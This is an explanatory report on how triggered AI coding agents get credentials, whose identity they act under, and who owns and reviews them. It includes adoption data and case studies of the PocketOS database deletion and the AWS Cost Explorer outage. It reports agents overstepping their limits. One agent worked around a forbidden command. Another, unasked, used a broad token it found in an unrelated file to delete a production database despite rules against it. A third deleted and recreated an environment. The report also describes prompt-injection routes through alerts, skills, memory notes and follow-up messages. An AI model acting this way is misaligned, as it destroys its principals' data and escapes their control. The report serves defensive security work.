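# Permissions and review for triggered AI agents in software organisations of different sizes

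## What is a triggered AI agent, and what access does it need?

A triggered AI agent is an AI agent that runs on a schedule, in response to an event or when another program calls it, without a person starting each run. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and make changes over many steps before it stops. Software organisations use triggered agents to sort incoming bug reports, review proposed code, look into failed tests and respond to alerts from running systems. Someone sets the agent up once by saving a configuration that specifies its instructions, triggers, tools and credentials, and the code it may work on. This configuration, called the automation, may run hundreds of times without its author looking at it again.

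Much of this work happens on GitHub, a code-hosting service where each project keeps its code in a repository. Programmers make changes on a branch, a separate line of work, and then open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main code. Opening a pull request and reporting a bug are both events that can start an agent.

### Scripts, assistants and triggered agents

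Programmers have run jobs on timers for decades, often with the Unix tool cron. Many teams also use a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests the code whenever someone changes it. Some developers think triggered agents are nothing more than this. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what practitioners have written about the practice and found critics who dismissed it as "a renamed cron job".

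The same trigger can start a script or an agent, but an agent picks its commands during the run. A script carries out the commands its author wrote, so the author can list in advance which files it will read and which services it will call. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an example from the .NET runtime's repository. An agent starts every 12 hours, investigates failed tests and files reports on them. A second agent reads those reports and attempts repairs, or asks the code's owners for help when it cannot find a fix. Nobody could write these repairs as a script, because nobody knows beforehand what will break.

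This flexibility makes permissions harder to set. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the logs of several hundred thousand runs. In one run, an agent tried to publish a summary of a bug report with a shell command. A rule forbade the command, so the agent announced "a different approach" and published the summary anyway. A simple script would have stopped with an error. The result was harmless, and probably what the maintainers wanted. But anyone who grants such an agent a credential has to consider everything the credential allows, not only the use they had in mind.

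A triggered agent also differs from an interactive assistant, where a developer types a request, watches the agent work and can interrupt it or refuse a command. Usually nobody watches a triggered agent work, and the first person to see the result may be whoever reads the pull request the next morning. The distinction is less clear when a developer writes a comment asking an agent to fix something, because the comment is technically an event but a person has still requested the run. Lulla and colleagues treat such cases as interactive use, which fits the definition above.

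### When the products arrived, and how common they are

Triggered agents are slightly older than the products now sold under that description. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, traced the earliest examples in their data to 2023, when some projects began to use AI tools that reviewed each pull request. General-purpose versions came in early 2026:

- GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside GitHub's own automation service, GitHub Actions, entered technical preview in February. GitHub (2026) moved it to public preview on June 11. It became generally available on October 28, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*.
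- The coding tool Cursor added Cursor's *Automations* in March. SpaceX has since renamed Cursor, as Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.
- Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, gained "routines" on April 14, which Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) presented as a research preview.

The best evidence on adoption comes from public repositories, where researchers can read the files that start the agents. Ogenrwot and colleagues searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes). They found that 6,345 had contained an agent workflow at some point and that 4,598, or 2.3%, still had one in October 2026. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had used one, compared with 2.6% of older ones. The researchers estimate that 44% of adopting repositories lose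 their agent workflows within a year, although some may only have moved them somewhere the search did not cover.

That 2.3% includes workflows that a person starts by hand and some files that only configure an agent. Lulla and colleagues applied a stricter test, leaving out runs that a person requests and looking for evidence that the agent had worked. They confirmed autonomous agents in 217 of 36,487 repositories, or 0.59%. The two samples differ, so the figures do not bracket the true rate exactly, but they suggest that triggered agents remain unusual in established open-source projects. Written instructions for coding agents are far more common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) counted 5,998 sets of them among 22,854 popular repositories, roughly one in four.

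Larger published totals are harder to interpret. Khelifi and colleagues' log collection covers 25,014 workflows built with GitHub Agentic Workflows in 5,051 repositories, and 4.1 million run records. But Ogenrwot and colleagues found that only 506 of the active repositories they studied had ever used that tool, so most of the 5,051 are probably copies of other projects, or small or new ones. An agent also may not have done anything in a recorded run. About two thirds of the 1.6 million log archives that Khelifi and colleagues downloaded were empty, and in a sample of the empty ones, most came from runs that had skipped every job.

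The usual trigger depends on the tool. Schedules accounted for 45% of the non-empty logs from GitHub Agentic Workflows. Among the 217 projects that Lulla and colleagues confirmed, most of which used Claude Code, 180 ran agents mainly in response to repository events, typically to review a new pull request. The agents' tasks are mostly modest. Ogenrwot and colleagues classed 38% of current agent workflows as review, 34% as triage (sorting and labelling incoming reports) and only 6% as writing code to carry out a task.

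All of these counts miss private repositories, where most companies keep their code. They also miss agents whose schedules sit on a vendor's servers or a developer's own machine, so Cursor's automations and Anthropic's routines hardly appear in them. The only data on companies comes from surveys. Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of its 100 respondents were still using code completion or agents that a person directs, and only a small fraction had cloud agents that respond to events. Coder sells managed development environments, so it has an interest in the result. Shimel's *The AI Agent Race* (2026) reports a survey of 839 decision-makers by the research firm Futurum, in which 5.84% described their use as autonomous end-to-end agents. Both results are consistent with the open-source data, but neither survey measured triggered agents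 specifically.

### One run, from alert to merge

Anthropic's documentation for routines includes an example of an agent responding to an alert. *Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma) describes a similar arrangement that Cursor's engineers use for their own incidents. A run like this does more than a typical review or triage job and uses nearly every kind of credential a triggered agent might need.

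Most of those credentials are tokens. A token is a string that a service accepts as proof that its holder may act, and anyone who has it can use it. Its scope defines which resources and operations it covers, in which environment and for how long. Its reach is everything the holder could use it to read, change or delete, whether or not the task requires that access.

The run begins when a monitoring tool notices that errors have passed a threshold. The tool sends a web request containing a token and the text of the alert to an address used only for this automation. Anthropic limits the token to starting that routine, so a thief could not use it to fetch code or logs, but could start unwanted runs and write the text that the routine adds to the agent's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. The outsider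 may not need the token, because alerts often quote error messages, which can repeat whatever a user typed into the product. When Khelifi and colleagues labelled the written instructions in 288 agent workflows, only 9.4% addressed prompt injection, though some of the others may have relied on protections elsewhere.

A session then starts on the vendor's cloud servers. The automation's author may have given it passwords and keys as environment variables, which are settings that any program in the session can read. It may also have connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as a chat system. Anthropic includes all of the author's connectors unless the author removes them, and the agent runs without asking for approval. Many of these credentials will be inherited tokens, which the agent receives from a person, role, machine or workflow and which nobody issued for this task. An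 injected instruction or a mistake could lead the agent to use them for something else. InfoQ's *How GitHub Is Securing Agentic Workflows in Modern CI CD Systems* gives the example of an agent that reads credentials from local files or logs and sends them out of the system. The standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires.

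Next, the session clones the repository, making a working copy. For a private repository, this requires a GitHub credential with read permission, which could expose the company's source code and any passwords left in it. In Anthropic's routines, the credential comes from the author's GitHub connection. On systems that support it, an organisation could instead use a service account, an identity that belongs to a program or team rather than a person.

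The agent reads the logs to find the cause of the alert. At Cursor, it does this through a connection to Datadog, a monitoring service. It needs only read access for this, but logs can contain customers' data, and the agent could copy some of it into a pull request that many people will see. If the credential also allows changes, the agent could switch off the alert it was meant to investigate.

The agent then edits a working copy of the code, which requires no credential and affects nothing outside the session. Running the code is riskier. If the session holds a key to the production database, which serves real customers, a test or clean-up command could alter live data. The reviewer would not see this in the pull request, which shows only changes to code.

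When the fix is ready, the agent sends its branch to GitHub and opens a draft pull request. This requires a credential with write permission, which could be used to overwrite the main code or delete other people's branches if misused. By default, Anthropic lets a routine push only to branches whose names begin with "claude/". This is a simple form of staging, which means holding a change in a separate place until it has been checked. GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further and gives the agent no write permission by default. A run can still be useful with less access. Khelifi and colleagues describe a weekly agent in one of Microsoft's Azure repositories where settings prevented it from opening a pull request. The agent saved a branch and reported the proposed change as an issue, and a maintainer refined the work and merged it.

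Finally, a person reviews the pull request and merges it, using their own permission to change the main code. This is an approval step, meaning the work cannot continue until an authorised person or program agrees. If the reviewer misses a fault, it enters the main code and, in companies that release automatically, may reach customers within minutes. Many organisations therefore apply separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. This rule is harder to apply to an agentic pull request, one whose code an AI agent mainly wrote, because the agent may have opened it under the name of the engineer who wants to approve it.

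An organisation of any size that sets up a triggered agent has three decisions to make. The first is what the agent may access, including any keys and connectors that happen to be available in the session. The second is what a person must check before it takes effect, given that a pull request covers the code but not the commands the agent ran. The third is who is responsible for the result, since the agent may have run overnight and the engineer who configured it may have changed teams.

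## Whose identity does the agent act under, and who owns the automation?

A service treats an agent's request as coming from the account that the agent's token belongs to. The choice of account therefore affects what the agent can reach, whose name appears on its work and whether it keeps running after someone leaves the company. Current products offer three arrangements: the agent acts as the person who created the automation, acts as a service account, or uses a temporary token that belongs to a single job.

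The owner of an automation is whoever keeps its instructions up to date, can stop it and answers for what it does. The creator is often the owner by default. A service account can provide the identity an agent acts under but cannot own the automation, so a team that uses one still has to decide who is responsible.

The clearest evidence on these arrangements is product documentation. It applies directly to companies, but it does not show which of the available settings customers choose.

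### Acting as the person who created the automation

Each Claude Code routine belongs to one person's account, and that person cannot share it with teammates. (Anthropic now calls routines "scheduled tasks", although a routine can run on events alone and parts of the product still use the older name.) The routine's commits and pull requests carry its owner's GitHub name. It uses the owner's linked accounts to post in Slack or file tickets, so a colleague may not realise that an agent wrote the message.

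The routine inherits much of what its creator can do. It can read and make changes through every connector the creator has not removed. On Anthropic's servers, a routine pushes code with the creator's own GitHub access, so it can bypass any branch rule that the creator's access can bypass. The same instructions could therefore do more damage in a senior engineer's routine than in a junior engineer's.

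Cursor offers a similar option called "Me". According to Cursor's *Security overview*, a cloud agent can reach only the repositories that the user who triggered it could already reach. But Cursor puts the creator's name on some actions and its own name on others. The table combines Anthropic's rules with those from Cursor's automations page and *Secrets & Network*.

| Action | Claude Code routine | Cursor, running as "Me" | Cursor, running as a service account |
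|---|---|---|---|
| Commit on GitHub | Creator | "Cursor Agent"; the creator may appear as co-author | "Cursor Agent", with no person named |
| Pull request | Creator | Creator | `cursor` |
| Review comment or approval | Creator | `cursor` | `cursor` |
| Slack message | Creator's linked account | Cursor bot | Cursor bot |

A manager tracing one engineer's Cursor automation on GitHub would find its pull requests under the engineer's name, but its review comments under a name shared by all of the company's Cursor automations.

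This arrangement works badly when the creator leaves. If their GitHub connection lapses, a Claude Code routine skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. According to Anthropic's *What is your cancellation policy for the Team plan?*, removing someone from a Claude Team plan ends their access immediately. That presumably stops their routines too, but Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* covers only projects, chats and skills. Colleagues can keep using projects the person shared with them, but they cannot take over a routine, so someone would have to rebuild it under their own account with their own connectors.

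According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, when an admin removes a member, Cursor refuses that person's git tokens the next time a cloud agent tries to use them. It leaves their personal API keys in place, but admins on the Enterprise plan can revoke these on a page described in Cursor's *Members, Roles, and Seat Types*. An automation that ran as the departed member can probably no longer fetch or push code. If teammates could see the automation, an admin can get it working again by switching it to a service account. If it was private, admins can view and disable it, but only its creator can change the sharing settings.

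An automation is orphaned when it loses the person responsible for it. Some orphaned automations stop, and the team may only find out weeks later that nothing has been checking the nightly test failures. Others keep running. An engineer who moves to another team usually keeps the same accounts, so their automations may continue long after the engineer stops reading the results. If the new job gives those accounts access to more sensitive systems, the old automations may gain that access too.

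### Acting as a service account

Augment Code (2025), which sells a coding agent, added service accounts because running automations under individual accounts had made tokens hard to manage and ownership unclear. Similarly, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face presents service accounts as a way to keep automated work running as people join or leave (*Service Accounts for Enterprise organizations*, 2026).

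In Cursor, only a team admin can switch an automation to a service account. The automation then stops using its creator's credentials, and the team pays for its runs. Someone has to generate a new key for any outside tool that starts the automation, and reconnect any service that relied on the creator's personal login. This work also makes the team look at what the automation was using.

The new account inherits nothing from the creator, but it may have access to more code. Cursor's *Service Accounts* states that these accounts can start agents on any repository the company has authorised for Cursor's GitHub app. If a company has authorised 200 repositories and an engineer can open 15 of them, moving the engineer's automation to a service account could give it access to all 200, even though its task has not changed. Admins appear to be able to limit this access, because Cursor's audit log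 includes an event for changing which repositories a service account's key covers.

Cursor also now creates a separate service account for each automation. An earlier version of its documentation describes one service account for all of a team's shared automations. If one automation needed a connection to the incident system, the team had to add it to the account they all used. With separate accounts, an admin can shut down one without stopping the other automations, and a connection made for one automation need not be available to another.

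Some older automations stay on the shared account until someone next saves them, so those that nobody maintains are likely to stay there longest. GitHub also still shows every pull request from a service account under the name `cursor`, so a reviewer has to look in Cursor to find out which automation opened it.

A service account keeps working after the creator leaves. This prevents a useful job from stopping unexpectedly, but a stoppage might have led someone to ask whether the company still needed the job. Augment Code's service-account tokens never expire unless someone revokes them, and Cursor's service accounts have no spending limit until an admin sets one. Cursor recommends archiving unused accounts, but archiving an account stops any automation that still depends on it, and the ID in the account's name does not match the automation's own ID.

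### Acting with a temporary token for one job

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses the third arrangement. At the start of each job, GitHub Actions issues a token that expires when the job ends. The workflow's author lists the job's permissions at the top of the workflow file. The agent cannot write by default, so a separate job makes changes such as posting a comment.

If the owner of a repository and a new colleague write the same workflow file, the job gets the same permissions, because the token does not carry the author's own access. GitHub shows the job's actions under a bot's name, and the repository's history shows who wrote the instructions.

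This token only works on GitHub, so an agent that also needs to read a company's logs or post in its chat system needs another credential. For large cloud providers such as Amazon's AWS, the job can request a short-lived identity token from GitHub and use it to log in, so the team does not have to store a permanent key. The provider's own rules then determine what the job can do there. For many other services, the team has to store a password or key, which carries whatever permissions its issuer gave it.

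If the author leaves, the workflow file stays in the repository and colleagues can edit it. But the workflow may still depend on the author. For example, a team might have stored the author's personal token to pay for the AI model. GitHub recommends that organisations with a subscription to Copilot, its AI coding service, use the job's own token instead and pay centrally. GitHub also sends notices about a scheduled workflow to the person who created it or last changed its schedule, so a warning may go to someone who no longer works on the project.

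### Why permission to edit is permission to use the credentials

Anyone who can edit an automation can indirectly use everything its credentials can reach, because they can change the agent's instructions without seeing the token. For example, a contractor with no access to the customer database could edit an automation that has access, adding an instruction to copy some records into a pull request.

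In Cursor, who could edit an automation used to depend on the identity it ran under. Only the creator could manage an automation that ran as them, and only admins could manage one that ran as the team's service account. In a forum request, *Team-owned Automations should support collaborative editing by team members*, a user pointed out that one engineer often creates an automation and another maintains it. The user proposed separate settings for who the automation runs as and who can edit it.

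Cursor's current settings work much like this. An automation can be private, visible to the team or editable by the team, and a separate setting determines which identity it uses. This makes it easier to share maintenance, but the documentation appears to allow an automation to run as its creator while the whole team can edit it, which is risky because any teammate could then use the creator's credentials. Cursor's plug-in for Terraform, a tool for managing settings as files, allows team editing only with a service account. This is safer, although the service account may still give team members the use of access they do not have themselves.

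People can also direct an agent without editing its automation. Cursor lets them send follow-up messages to a cloud agent, including one started by an automation. Admins can limit follow-ups to the agent's creator, let teammates send them only to agents started by service accounts, or let teammates send them to any agent. Cursor warns in its *Cloud Agents settings* that a follow-up could tell the agent to print secrets or act with its creator's tokens. It advises admins to treat the setting as carefully as shared SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to servers.

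The forum report *Cursor Cloud Agent sessions are shared across users* demonstrates the problem. One person asked an agent in Slack to create a ticket in Jira, a task tracker. When a second person asked the agent in the same thread to comment on the ticket, the comment appeared under the first person's name. Cursor replied that it intends this behaviour when an admin allows follow-ups for every agent. The user who filed the report also said that anyone with the agent's web link could direct it regardless of the setting, which contradicts Cursor's documentation. Cursor's reply did not address that point. A person started this agent by hand, but automations run on the same cloud agents, so they probably carry the same risk.

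Claude Code looks stricter because only the creator can edit a routine, but a routine also loads skills (saved sets of instructions) from the repository it clones. A colleague who can merge a change to those files can influence what the agent does with the creator's accounts. Cursor's automations have a similar weakness in their memory feature, which keeps notes between runs. Cursor warns that untrusted input could leave misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs, so an outsider might change the agent's behaviour without permission to edit the automation.

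GitHub Agentic Workflows puts an agent's instructions and permissions in the same file, so one edit can change both. A team that requires review for code changes can require it for this file too, and the Git history keeps every version.

### Who can stop an automation, and what the records show

Cursor's team admins can disable any automation, including a private one. Anthropic lets a routine's creator pause it individually, while the Owner of a Team or Enterprise organisation can only stop every member's routines at once. If a routine malfunctions while its creator is unavailable, the Owner may have to choose between letting it run and stopping everyone's routines.

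On Cursor's Enterprise plan, the audit log records each time someone creates, edits, enables, disables or deletes an automation that the team shares. Each entry lists the fields that changed but never includes the text of prompts, so an investigator could learn who edited an automation and when, but not what they told it to do.

The audit log excludes automation runs and all private automations, even though private automations run with a person's own credentials. Admins can review what cloud agents did in a separate dashboard, so an investigator may need to check both places to connect a change with its effects.

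Many of these controls depend on the customer's plan. An individual Cursor account has no sharing menu, so its automations always run as the account holder. Teams get the sharing settings, but the audit log and the review of members' personal keys require the Enterprise plan. Cursor's documentation is less clear about who can use service accounts. The main service accounts page lists them as Enterprise-only, while the automations page describes them as an option for teams and adds that Enterprise teams can view them in a list. Smaller customers may therefore get a service account for an automation without all the tools for managing it.

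Anthropic includes routines in all its paid plans, including those for individuals. The Owner's switch is available on Team and Enterprise plans. Only Enterprise customers can use custom roles to decide which members may have routines. Hugging Face also limits its service accounts to Enterprise customers. A small company may run its agents under an engineer's account because its plan offers no alternative.

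### Maintaining instructions, including borrowed ones

An automation needs an owner even when nobody leaves, because someone has to check whether it still works. Claude Code marks a run as "succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent did nothing useful because a connector was missing or the network blocked a request. To find out, someone has to open the run and read it.

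The best measurements of this maintenance come from Khelifi and colleagues, who studied workflows built with GitHub Agentic Workflows. They searched GitHub for the files the tool generates and kept the 365 repositories with at least 10 stars, a rough sign that other people find a project useful. They traced the generated files back to the instructions developers had written. After removing empty and non-English files, they had 1,248 instruction files in 276 repositories, with 20,841 changes between July 2025 and August 2026.

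The researchers studied how maintenance develops in workflow files with at least 120 days between their first and last recorded changes. Developers were still updating 78.2% of these files in the fourth month. The sample covers only 348 files in 43 repositories and excludes any that developers abandoned early, so it cannot show how many workflows people maintain. Many workflows outside the sample probably do not last, judging by how often Ogenrwot and colleagues found that repositories lose them.

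The study found that, among workflows that last, changes in the typical project fell from 31.2 lines per 100 in the first month to 5.6 in the second, with no significant change from month to month after that. Changes to settings alone, with the instructions left as they were, rose from 36.7% of all changes in the first month to 71.7% in the fourth. These settings include schedules, tools and permissions, which the study does not count separately, but a company that reviews an agent's permissions only once, before launch, could easily miss later changes.

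The .NET runtime project uses an agent to help with this work. It reads the maintainers' comments and the results from the agents that investigate and repair failed tests, then proposes better instructions for those agents. After maintainers rejected one agent's attempt to change a cryptography test, it proposed a rule that would send similar cases to the experts responsible. It did much of the maintenance, but a person decided whether to change what the agents could do on their own, and reviewed and merged a version of the rule in July 2026.

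Some projects rely on instructions they do not maintain themselves. Khelifi and colleagues found that 108 of the 365 projects (29.6%) used instructions hosted in another repository for at least one workflow. That repository might belong to another team in the same organisation or to strangers, and the study does not separate the two.

When a project borrows another author's instructions, that author decides what they say, but the project supplies the credentials and deals with the results. The author may not know that the project exists. A change to the original takes effect only after the borrower brings it in and regenerates the workflow. The borrower can inspect the new version at that point, so it makes sense to hold the borrower responsible for accepting it. Khelifi and colleagues recommend treating the instructions like any other external dependency, which means recording the version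 in use, following changes to the original, and checking for new permissions, tools or costs before regenerating.

The study covers public projects that use one tool, but the same division can arise inside a company when a central team writes instructions for everyone. The central team can own the shared instructions, but each team that runs them needs someone who knows which credentials its copy uses and can switch that copy off.

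## How does a broad inherited token enlarge the damage?

The harm an agent causes depends on how often it makes mistakes and how much each mistake affects. Better models and clearer instructions can make mistakes rarer. A token's scope has little effect on how often mistakes happen, but it limits what each one can affect, because a service rejects any request the token does not cover. A company can therefore limit in advance how much damage its agent could do, even if it cannot predict the agent's behaviour.

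An inherited token can give an agent more access than its task needs, and people may not notice until the agent uses that access. This happened in April 2026, when an agent deleted a small company's database, and reportedly in December 2025, when an agent interrupted an Amazon service. People started both agents by hand, so neither was a triggered agent.

### Counting what a token can reach

Railway hosts other companies' software and organises their resources in layers. An account can belong to several workspaces, and each workspace contains projects. A project has environments, which are separate copies of the product. Typically, the product's users use the production environment and developers test changes in the staging environment. A database keeps its data on a volume, which works like a disk.

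A hypothetical account has two workspaces, each with three projects. Each project has a production and a staging environment, and each environment has one volume, so the account has 12 volumes, six of them in production. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment of a project. The last row of the table adds a token that Railway does not list, which could only manage domains (the web addresses where customers find a product).

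| Token | Calculation | Volumes it could delete | Production volumes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 2 workspaces × 3 projects × 2 environments | 12 | 6 |
| One workspace | 3 projects × 2 environments | 6 | 3 |
| One environment | 1 environment | 1 | 1 or 0 |
| Domains only | No access to volumes | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent working on the staging copy of one project asks Railway to delete the wrong volume. With the account token, Railway would delete any of the other 11 volumes the agent named, but it would refuse the same request if the agent had a token limited to that staging environment.

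The number of volumes a token can reach is only a rough guide to the possible loss. Each request deletes one volume, so an agent with the account token would have to make 12 bad requests to delete all 12. Volumes also differ in value, and the one volume that a token for a single production environment reaches could hold every customer's records.

A broad token can also come to reach more without anyone changing it. If the company adds a fourth project to one workspace, the tokens for that workspace and for the account each reach two more volumes. Restricting members' access does not necessarily restrict a token's. Railway lets some larger customers limit which projects each member can open, but according to Railway's *Access groups*, a workspace token still reaches every project. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to an administrator's access.

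### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model deleted the company's production database. Founder Jer Crane published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found the Railway token it needed for the deletion in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove domains.

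The agent then sent Railway's API one request containing the token and the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

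PocketOS eventually got its data back, as Crane announced in an April 27 message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane had written more than 30 hours after the deletion that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Much of the disruption therefore came from the wait, during which PocketOS's customers had to work without three months of records.

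Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up their own. The agent's request had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. PocketOS was lucky that the disaster backups existed, since Crane did not know about them and could not have restored them himself.

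Crane's project rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked. Such rules can reduce the chance of a mistake, but Railway had no way to enforce them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Press reports presented this as a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, warns that a model can write a convincing explanation that has no causal connection to what it did. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but the warning is sound. The main facts do not depend on the agent's explanation, because Crane and Railway published the same request and agree that the token permitted it.

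The incident also shows why checking only the token a team meant to give its agent is not enough. The agent was working in staging and could not finish with the credentials it had, so it looked for others. An agent can do anything allowed by any credential it can find. If a session has a staging token in its settings and an account token in an old script, the agent effectively has the account token.

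### Railway's reversible delete

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but not one that a program made through its API. Railway changed the API to match the dashboard within days of the incident. Its *Changelog #0288* cites the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

This protection does not depend on the token. An agent with far too much access can still delete a production volume and take the product offline, but the company can recover the data if someone notices in time. The protection does not help when an agent copies or reveals data, because a leak cannot be undone. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions a case in which researchers tricked a GitHub agent into leaking private repository data.

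The delay also covers only some kinds of loss. Railway's *Backups* still warns, as of December 2026, that wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, deletes all its backups. In *Production Data Loss*, a post on Railway's forum, muckenhammer-create (2026) described accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply mentioned the 48-hour period for deleted volumes but indicated that it did not apply to wiped ones. Railway's guide to the Postgres database system recommends exporting the data separately, because Railway does not intend volume backups to protect against losing the volume itself.

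### Could a narrower token have prevented it?

Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning it had full control. He said that nothing warned him of this when he created the token, and that he would not have stored it if he had known.

Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens already existed and that this one had account scope, the broadest available. But he conceded that Railway's interface had not made the choice clear and that "the path of least resistance" gave the token more access than the work required. Both sides therefore agree that the token was much too broad and that a customer could easily create one like it without realising.

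Crane and Railway disagree about what else Crane could have done. Railway's documentation supports Railway on environments and resources, since a project token works in only one environment of one project. But it supports Crane on operations, since it doesn't describe any token that customers can create in the dashboard as allowing some operations and forbidding others. When mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum whether the API offered read-only access, the answer was that a token takes on its user's access, so a customer could invite an extra user with a limited role and create a token for that user. Another customer later asked for a proper read-only token to use with AI agents.

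The lack of a limit on which operations a token could perform may have mattered more to PocketOS than the choice among Railway's existing tokens. Crane needed the token to manage domains for the company's services. If those services ran in production, the narrowest suitable token was one for the production environment, and Railway documents no restriction that would stop such a token from deleting the production volume. A staging token would have protected the database but could not have managed the production domains. Only a token limited to domain operations could have managed them without putting the data at risk.

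Limiting which resources a token can reach helps most in organisations with many projects. In the invented account, replacing an account token with one for a single environment reduces the reach from 12 volumes to one. A start-up with a single product may have only one production database, which every Railway token that works in production could reach. Such a company gains more from limiting which operations the token can perform.

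Railway now has separate login instructions for AI agents, which tell them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It also supports OAuth, which lets a user approve an application's access without handing over a password. The user can limit that access to particular projects and grant it at the level of viewer, member or administrator. A viewer presumably cannot delete a volume, so this comes closer to the limit Crane wanted. OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, whereas Crane's token was long-lived and still worked when the agent found it. But the three access levels are still coarse, and Railway still lists no ordinary token just for managing domains.

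### The Cost Explorer interruption

The second incident involved a much larger organisation, Amazon's cloud division AWS. In December 2025, its Cost Explorer service, which shows customers what they are spending, stopped working for a time in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent was involved in the 13-hour interruption. Its account, summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, came from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

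In the newspaper article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for these changes, although they normally would have.

Amazon published a reply the next day blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event "extremely limited" and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

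The Financial Times describes what the tool did, while Amazon describes the access that made it possible, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", and so accepts that they were involved. Both accounts indicate that the agent used an engineer's access, which was broader than it should have been or lacked a check that normally applied.

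The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more sharply about a second incident. The newspaper reported that another of Amazon's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had also caused an outage. Amazon first told the newspaper that both cases were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", but later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if something went wrong in a system that Amazon does not count as part of AWS. Without more detail from Amazon, the second incident is too uncertain to use as evidence about permissions.

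### Does Amazon's argument count against narrower access?

Amazon was defending its AI tools, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) notes that Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. Its argument still has some force, because if an engineer could have caused the same interruption by typing a command, the interruption alone does not prove that agents make more mistakes than people.

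However, the possibility that other tools could cause the same harm is a reason to narrow the role's access. If the role was too broad, correcting it would have limited the damage from any user, whether a person, a script or an agent.

Amazon made a similar distinction after further incidents in March 2026. It said that only one of them involved AI, and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed its systems for allowing a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". This separates the error from the size of its consequences and holds Amazon's own controls responsible for the latter. Fortune also reports that an internal document had originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

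Amazon's argument is weaker on how often such errors happen. Some tools may be much more likely than others to delete an environment, even if any tool could. An engineer who knows what depends on the system might hold a permission for years without using it, while an agent searching for a way to finish its task might try it on the first run. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no rates to support this. If agents use spare permissions more readily than people, a role that was tolerable for an engineer could be too broad for an agent working on the engineer's behalf.

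A narrower role might not have prevented this interruption. The published accounts do not describe the task the engineers gave Kiro. If the task was to rebuild part of the environment, Kiro may have needed permission to delete it, and only a check on the particular change could have stopped the mistake. Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to production.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has since used its re:Invent conference to preview identities for agents that are separate from their users' identities. As with a service account, someone still has to decide what each agent may access.

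### What carries over to triggered agents

Railway would have treated the PocketOS request the same way if a schedule had started the agent, because the token would have been the same. The reach calculation and the value of a narrower token therefore apply equally to triggered agents.

Abdelwahab wrote that the PocketOS agent found the broad token on the user's own machine. A triggered agent on a vendor's servers would not find a token stored only on an engineer's laptop, but it could find one in the repository or among the session's credentials. The AWS case applies more directly than the PocketOS case to automations that run as their creator.

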